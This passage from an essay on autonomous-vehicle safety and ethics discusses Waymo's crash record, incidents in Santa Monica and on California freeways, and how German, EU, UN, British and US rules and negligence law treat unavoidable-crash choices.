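Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the distance people drive. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Americans don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such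 correction, so if anything they make human drivers look safer than they are.

People on foot or on two wheels seem to have gained at least as much as everyone else, which suggests that self-driving cars don't shift risk onto people outside them. The cars were involved in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, 93% fewer than the 93 expected. Crashes that injured cyclists were 86% below the expected number, and crashes that injured motorcyclists were 82% below it.

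People in other cars may have gained less. Subtracting the last row of the table from the one above gives the crashes in which an airbag inflated only in another vehicle. These fell by roughly 56%, compared with 95% for crashes in which an airbag inflated in the Waymo car. Rear-end crashes are a more ordinary explanation for this gap than Waymo putting its passengers first. A car can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind, and in such a crash the airbag often inflates in the striking car. Injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another fell by only 48%, compared with 96% for those between vehicles at junctions.

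Independent researchers found a smaller but still large benefit. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same four cities. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, although their rate in Austin was higher than human drivers'. The study covered an earlier period and included less serious crashes, so it doesn't contradict Waymo's figures.

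Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also caution that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped beforehand, and that the worst crashes are rare. American drivers have a little over one fatality per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would be expected to have only about three over Waymo's whole distance. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do is strong, but the cars haven't driven far enough for a precise estimate of their fatality rate.

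### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and estimates from its own model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

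The comparison gives the imagined human driver the same starting speed as the car, so it covers only who would have braked sooner, not how fast either should have been going. If the car had arrived at 15 mph and braked just as hard over the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching the child. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and many parents would have driven very slowly. Federal regulators opened an investigation into whether the car had been careful enough for such a place.

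Waymo's model may well be right about reaction times, but the decision that mattered came several seconds earlier. The software may have misinterpreted the scene, failing to recognise that a child could run out from behind any parked car at a school drop-off. Or it may have recognised this and still given too much priority to making progress. We can't tell from the speeds alone which happened.

### Cones, patrol cars and a lowered barrier

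Some of the clearest cases of cars misreading the road in 2026 hurt nobody. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that three driverless Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone on 5 November. The next day, in San Francisco, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling repeated incursions into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the construction zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, but it paused freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

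The cars had made similar mistakes in May. Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that this halt to freeway rides in California was the company's second in 2026. If one human driver misunderstands a row of cones, the next will probably get it right, but three robotaxis with the same software can all make the same mistake, and the fleet may keep making it until engineers find a fix.

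Human drivers understand a patrol car weaving slowly across a freeway as an order to stay back. Software that looks for a clear path may treat it as a slow vehicle with a gap beside it. An objective that rewards progress and penalises collisions then favours using the gap, though no theory of crash ethics would have recommended overtaking the patrol vehicles. Engineers can teach the software to recognise a traffic break, and probably will, but until they do, a penalty for disobeying the police has no effect because the software does not recognise the order.

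Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, discussed the freeway ban alongside the company's safety record. The two are compatible because Waymo's comparison counts crashes on ordinary streets, while the ban concerned freeways and cars that had endangered workers without hitting them. A car can have few crashes and still badly misread certain scenes if those scenes are uncommon or other people get out of the way.

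In San Diego, also in 2026, a self-driving car reversed through a lowered barrier to get clear of rail tracks. Normally a car must not pass a lowered barrier, and a planner that treated this as a hard constraint would have kept the car on the tracks. But the barrier is there to keep cars away from trains, so driving through it to leave the tracks serves its purpose. A planner could make the right choice without understanding that purpose if it penalised hitting a barrier much less than being hit by a train. This favours weights over absolute rules, provided the software can detect that the car is on a railway.

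### Whether a car has ever chosen a victim

No publicly documented crash seems to have involved a self-driving car choosing which of two people to injure. In Tempe and San Francisco, the software never compared harm to one person with harm to another. Automated cars mostly hit things other than people. NHTSA (2026) sorted 144 frontal crashes involving a single driver and found that 111 were with stationary or miscellaneous objects (including debris, chains and automatic gate arms), 12 were with parked vehicles, and 21 were with pedestrians or animals.

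Waymo's figures give a rough upper limit on how common such choices could have been. Its cars had 24 crashes that injured a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist in 271.3 million miles. If the car had chosen its victim in all of them, which is very unlikely, that would be one such choice per 11 million miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than 900 years to drive that far. But people drive an estimated 12 trillion miles worldwide each year, and the same rate over that distance would mean about a million cases. The true rate is presumably far lower, and the record is compatible with anything from almost no cases to a great many.

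Crash reports are also a poor way to tell whether a car chose between victims. They record what the car hit, how badly anyone was hurt and whether an airbag inflated, but usually not the paths that the planner rejected. If a car swerved away from a pedestrian and struck a cyclist, the report might describe only a collision with a cyclist. If the car missed them both, there might be no report, even if it had endangered the cyclist to spare the pedestrian.

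Companies also write the first reports themselves. Koopman recounts that Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to the federal regulator did not mention that its car had dragged the woman. If a company can omit something that its own cameras recorded, it can also omit how its planner ranked two dangerous paths. Even Exponent's much longer analysis was published with most of its description of the planning software blacked out.

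Perception errors make the evidence even harder to interpret. A second and a half before it hit Herzberg, Uber's car planned to steer to the right around an unknown object. If it had steered that way and struck someone else, a witness might have concluded that it had sacrificed one person for another, although the software had not classified either as a person. A crash can also look like a simple failure to brake when the planner had calculated a trade-off, accepting a higher risk to a cyclist to lower the risk to its passenger.

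Investigators could tell these cases apart if they had the planner's record of the paths it considered, the people it detected and the risk it estimated for each person. A network that turns sensor data directly into steering may not produce such a record. Investigators also could not learn about the small, repeated choices of lane position and speed from any single crash.

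## Who may fix the objective: laws, regulators and manufacturers

Carmakers rarely say publicly whom their cars would protect in a crash. Mercedes-Benz was an exception in October 2016, when Christoph von Hugo, who managed its driver assistance and safety systems, told the magazine *Car and Driver* that its future self-driving cars would put the people inside them first. Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, explains his reasoning. Crashes are chaotic, so a car that sacrifices its passenger to spare someone else can't know whether that person will ultimately be safe. Von Hugo concluded that the car should save the people it knows it can save.

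This argument is about probability and doesn't support putting passengers first in every case. Suppose a car can either drive on, killing every pedestrian in its way, or swerve, killing its passenger and giving each pedestrian a 70% chance of survival. Von Hugo's rule, which is to drive on, does less harm than swerving if there is one pedestrian (1 expected death against 1.3), but more if there are two (2 against 1.6).

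Daimler, the parent company, soon withdrew the claim and called it a misquotation. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed a statement in which Daimler denied that programmers or automated systems are "entitled to weigh the value of human lives". Daimler also said that it had made no decision in favour of passengers, that German law forbids choosing one person over another, and that it would follow the law and "what is deemed to be socially acceptable".

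Daimler left the decision to lawmakers and the public, but did not explain what its cars would do in the meantime. Renda (2018) observes in *Ethics, algorithms and self-driving cars* that having no specific rule is also a rule.

### The ruling on hijacked aircraft

The best-known authority for Daimler's claim about German law is the *Judgment of 15 February 2006* of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht). The court struck down a statute that allowed the defence minister, as a last resort, to have the air force shoot down an airliner that hijackers meant to use as a weapon.

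The court based its reasoning on human dignity, which the first article of the German constitution protects. The passengers and crew of a hijacked plane can neither escape nor influence what happens. A state that kills them to save people on the ground uses their deaths as a means and treats them as "mere objects". The court then rejected several replies:

- **Passengers accept the risk when they board.** The court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
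- **They are doomed anyway.** The court held that a life has the same protection however little of it remains, and that nobody on the ground could be sure the passengers were doomed.
- **They have become part of the weapon.** The court thought this denied that they were human beings at all.
- **The state must protect the people on the ground.** It must, but only by means that the constitution allows.

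The court also gave weight to uncertainty. A pilots' association had told it that interceptor pilots can learn little about what is happening on board, so a minister would often have to decide on suspicion alone.

The judges found that shooting down a plane that carries only attackers does not violate the attackers' dignity. Attackers can stop at any moment, and holding them to the consequences of their own choice respects them as people who make choices. This reasoning is close to Kauppinen's theory of liability, but the attackers plan to murder people, while Kauppinen's students only jumped over a wall.

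The ruling covers only what a legislature may authorise. The court left open how criminal law should judge a minister who gave the order anyway, and it did not consider what private companies may do. But a manufacturer needs the state's permission to put a car on the road, and a law requiring cars to kill a bystander whenever doing so would save more people would closely resemble the one the court struck down.

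### What the Ethics Commission allowed

In 2016 the German transport minister asked a commission of 14 people to draw up rules for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court, chaired it, and the members included lawyers, engineers, a philosopher, a Catholic bishop and executives of Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules, of which three deal with unavoidable crashes:

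- A car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- Nobody can standardise a genuine choice between one life and another, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical dispute.
- A car may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and may not offset victims against one another. Programming that generally reduces the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

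The commission had trouble even with the rule about property. Hitting a road tanker rather than a person could cause an oil spill, and damage to the power supply could endanger a whole city. The members adopted the rule anyway because engineers can apply it now and it should reduce harm in most cases.

One argument against programming cars to resolve dilemmas comes from criminal law. In Germany, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may decide afterwards, considering the driver's particular circumstances, that the driver was not to blame. A programmer can't turn that judgement into an instruction, because that would mean instructing every car to act unlawfully in the expectation that a court would excuse it.

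The commission defended programming cars to reduce injuries by using Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument that, before any crash happens, such programming lowers everyone's risk. It compared this programming to compulsory vaccination, which injures a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. Nida-Rümelin had addressed the commission's members while they were working on the rules.

### Whether the German rules fit together

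The commission forbids offsetting victims against one another but allows programming that reduces their number. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who served on it, tried to reconcile the two positions in the Technical University of Munich interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. He said that a hijacked plane contains real people whom we can identify, whereas programmers write a general rule without knowing who its victims will be.

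Lütge's contrast doesn't distinguish the cases. The German parliament also wrote a general rule without knowing who would be aboard, and the court still struck it down. When a fighter pilot fires, the victims are particular people, but by the time a car swerves, it has also detected a particular cyclist. Parliament corresponds to the programmer and the pilot to the car, so the contrast appears only if we compare the pilot with the programmer.

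The comparison with vaccination has a similar weakness, because a vaccine does not detect the person it will harm and then harm them for the sake of others nearby.

A better defence is that shooting down an airliner kills almost everyone aboard, while a manoeuvre usually only changes people's risk of harm. This argument is strong for small risks, such as those from a car's position in its lane, but weak for a swerve that would almost certainly kill someone, which is the case the ban on offsetting was meant to cover.

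Taken literally, the commission's condition that a program must reduce risk for every road user "in equal measure" is too strict. Waymo's record shows larger reductions in injuries to pedestrians than to motorcyclists, and few people would call the cars unacceptable for that reason. If the condition means only that everyone's risk must fall, cars could meet it while still favouring their passengers, as long as human drivers pose a greater risk to every group.

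The rules do not settle the three-option example. The barrier has the lowest expected number of deaths, so a program designed to reduce casualties would choose it. But the commission also holds that the law may not oblige a car's user to die for others, and Lütge infers that programmers may not sacrifice the driver and that the car should brake as hard as it can. The passenger faces a 12% risk of death rather than certain death, and the commission does not specify how high a risk must be before imposing it counts as a sacrifice. Without the barrier, the same program would choose the cycle lane, while the ban on offsetting would favour braking.

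The members thought a car might have to take the path that kills the fewest people when several are already in immediate danger, but they could not agree and recommended further study. This suggests a consistent reading, in which a car may aim to reduce the number of victims in everyday driving and among people it already endangers, but may never redirect the danger to somebody else to do so. This reading is close to Hübner and White's proposal and has the same difficulty in deciding who was already involved. If the permission to reduce casualties were read more broadly, the ban on offsetting would forbid nothing.

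The ban on personal features is clearer, but it slightly increases expected harm. An eighty-year-old is more likely than a thirty-year-old to die in the same impact, so a car that minimised expected harm would use age if it could estimate it. The commission accepts the extra harm for the sake of equal treatment. The ban applies only to unavoidable accidents, so a car may still slow down because the people on the pavement are children. However, a motion planner runs the same calculation many times a second, with no obvious point at which an accident becomes unavoidable and the ban begins to apply.

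### What the law of 2021 kept

In 2021 Germany added rules for driverless vehicles to its road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). Such a vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

1. Its design aims to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
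3. If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it does not weight them further by personal features.

The Act therefore includes the priority of people over property and the ban on using personal features. It omits the ban on offsetting victims against one another, the protection of uninvolved people and the permission to reduce the number of injuries. When it explained the bill to the Bundestag, the government argued that a list of solutions to particular dilemmas would always have gaps, and that general rules were a better framework for programmers. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, calls the Act's treatment of such dilemmas "(non-)regulation".

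The omissions matter because the number of people in danger is not a personal feature, so a car that always saves the larger group and a car that ignores numbers could both satisfy the three conditions. Sitting in the car may not be a personal feature either, since the government's examples are age, sex, and physical or mental constitution. The Act therefore doesn't clearly forbid the policy von Hugo described, though Daimler had called it illegal five years earlier. A court might still forbid it on constitutional grounds or under the general criminal law.

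Manufacturers must also give the Federal Motor Transport Authority a binding declaration that the car meets the technical requirements, including the three conditions, and repeat it in the operating manual. The government explained that, for a transitional period, the declaration would be enough for any requirement the authority could not yet test. The moral conditions are probably among these, because an examiner can't easily stage an unavoidable choice between two lives.

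The Act is more precise about situations where the car has time to wait. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop somewhere safe and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who may be far away. The supervisor might let it use the opposite lane to pass a broken-down vehicle, or cross at a traffic light stuck on red. If the supervisor suggests a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse it. This arrangement is something like Aristotle's equity, since a person can correct the rule in a particular case. But it works only when the car can wait, and the government expected cars to handle sudden problems on their own.

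Public authorities must also approve the area in which each vehicle operates, and they can exclude places where it would struggle, such as level crossings without barriers. Renda goes further and prefers policies that keep machines from having to make decisions about human lives, even when other policies look more efficient. Separate lanes and pedestrian bridges would prevent such decisions on some roads, though they cost money and can make streets less pleasant to walk along.

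Under the Act, the vehicle's keeper must store data including its position, speed, acceleration and software version after accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves. These data could help investigators after a crash, but they would not show whether the car had chosen a victim, because the Act does not list the paths that the planner rejected or the risks it estimated among the data to be stored.

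Few vehicles have tested these rules in practice. *Autonomes Fahren*, a survey of the law that the Bundestag's research service finished in May 2026, found no significant numbers of driverless vehicles in Germany, although many cities were running trials with buses. Mercedes and BMW had both just dropped a less advanced system, which lets drivers look away from the road for a time, because it was expensive and few customers wanted it.

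### Rules in the EU, the UN, Britain and the United States

The European Commission also asked experts for advice. Fourteen of them, including Jean-François Bonnefon and the philosopher John Danaher, wrote *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). They doubted that regulators could prescribe exact behaviour in unavoidable crashes, but thought a car's behaviour could still be acceptable if it followed from a fair way of distributing risk in all its driving. They also wanted cars to reduce the extra danger that pedestrians and cyclists face. Geisslinger and colleagues built their planner partly to express this advice mathematically.

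The advice is not binding, but Kirchmair notes that the EU followed Germany in August 2022 with Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which is. The regulation repeats the German ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics. It also forbids a car to put the lives of its passengers ahead of those of people outside it, though a manufacturer may give people outside the car priority. According to the Bundestag's research service, manufacturers can so far get EU-wide approval under the regulation only for small series of up to 1,500 driverless vehicles.

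*According to Whose Morals?* (2025), a Hungarian study, finds that the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires transparency, human oversight and accountability but prescribes no moral rules.

A United Nations forum writes vehicle rules that many countries share. Its Regulation 157, from 2020, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways until they ask the driver to take over. These cars must avoid a collision if they can do so safely and without causing another. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover the cases philosophers dispute, in which the car cannot meet that condition. In January 2026 a UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems. The draft relies mainly on evidence from the manufacturer, who must document its case that the system is safe and report on how the system performs in use.

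Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general safety standard instead of listing forbidden choices. The government must publish a statement of safety principles, framed so that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads become safer overall. Ministers must consult organisations that represent businesses, road users and road safety, and put the statement before Parliament. In the summer of 2025 they were still collecting evidence on what it should contain, and they planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. The standard resembles the one British courts already use to decide whether a person has driven carelessly. It does not settle who should bear the remaining danger.

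In the United States, no federal rule appears to specify how manufacturers should weigh one person's injury against another's. In 2016 guidance quoted by Renda, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, recognised that a car may sometimes be able to protect one person only by making another less safe. The agency wanted companies to develop their algorithms for such conflicts openly, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. The guidance was voluntary, and the agency dropped the topic when it revised the document a year later.

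Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) describes the traditional division of work, in which the federal government oversees vehicle safety standards, states license drivers, and local governments regulate road use. A self-driving car is both a vehicle and a driver, so its objective falls between federal and state responsibilities. Regulators have mostly acted after something went wrong. In November 2026, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had driven into construction zones. A recall can also change an objective, but only after someone has been hurt, as when Cruise had to stop its cars from pulling over after a collision with a pedestrian.

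| Rules | What they require when a crash threatens | What they leave to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2021 Act | Reduce harm, put human life first and ignore personal features | Whether numbers count, and how passengers weigh against others |
| EU, 2022 regulation | Ignore personal features and never rank people outside the car below its passengers | Whether numbers count, and whether people outside come first |
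| UN Regulation 157 | Avoid any collision that the car can safely avoid without causing another | What to do when every path leads to a collision |
| Britain, 2024 Act | Be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | Choices between people, unless the safety principles cover them |
| United States, federal rules | Nothing specific | Choices between people, within the limits of state law |

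Only the German and EU rules directly address choices between lives, and both mainly prohibit certain reasons for choosing. A manufacturer that follows them still has to set the numerical values in the car's objective.

### Whether ordinary care is enough

Some lawyers and engineers think lawmakers don't need to add much, because existing law already answers most cases. Chris Gerdes, who helped show how moral theories correspond to costs and constraints, has made this argument with colleagues. Every driver owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone they might injure. Drivers must go slowly enough to stop for what they can see, and must brake for people in the road even if those people are at fault. They may swerve into a clear space, but not into another person, because they owe that person care too.

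These duties resolve many famous cases. The car facing an oncoming truck may not mount the pavement and kill the elderly pedestrian. Ricky may not steer his truck into Sven to spare the three students, and the software doesn't need to work out whether the students were reckless. A car may not ram the skidding motorcyclist. In the three-option example, the car may not enter the cycle lane, so it should brake unless the law lets it use the barrier.

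These duties also have authority because courts and legislatures developed them in public over many years and they already bind everyone on the road. Public surveys lack that authority. According to Nyholm, John Harris also wants rules about life and death to come from slow legal and moral deliberation rather than from gut reactions to cartoons. The duty of care comes closer to meeting that standard than any objective a company designs in private.

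The main objection is that the law developed these duties for people who do not decide in advance how to react in a crash. Many American courts judge a driver in a sudden emergency by what a reasonable person would do with no time to think. If one startled driver swerves and another brakes, a court may excuse both. An engineer with months to think has no such excuse, and must give every car in the fleet the same instruction. Ordinary law does not settle which reaction the engineer should choose, because it excuses a range of them. The German commission made much the same point when it declined to turn legal judgments about blame into programming rules.

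Defenders can reply that the law already has a standard for people who plan, because it judges designers as well as drivers. The commission compared collision-avoidance software with airbags. A death caused by an airbag is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it took every safety measure people could reasonably expect.

This reply brings the original dispute back, because someone must decide what is reasonable to expect. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a person is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

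B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. Earlier, slowing down before a crossing cost about 670 hours for every million times a car did it. If an hour is worth $20 and preventing a death is worth $10 million, the delay costs $13,400, and slowing down is worthwhile if it prevents at least one death in about 750 million passes. That is an expected-harm calculation. On this view of negligence, the duty of care is a form of optimisation when engineers choose everyday precautions, and resembles a set of constraints only when a particular person is in the way.

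Existing duties also place little constraint on how cars divide small risks. A car may be driving with due care whether it passes midway between a lorry and a cyclist or keeps nearer the lorry, and no court would find fault with either on an uneventful trip. Yet on the invented figures used earlier, the choice changes the number of collisions with cyclists by about 400 in 100 million passes. Negligence law developed to judge one driver at a time, and courts using its usual methods would not detect this difference.

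A public body could look at whole fleets. The German commission wanted an independent agency to collect the lessons of crashes, and Lütge suggested that a neutral organisation should test cars before they go on sale and keep a catalogue of scenarios with common standards. Such a body would have more time to decide than a driver and a better claim to do so than a manufacturer, particularly if a legislature set its aims and it published its reasons. It could require companies to report how their cars distribute risk, and set limits without writing the software. Cars would still follow their manufacturer's objective in any scene missing from the catalogue.
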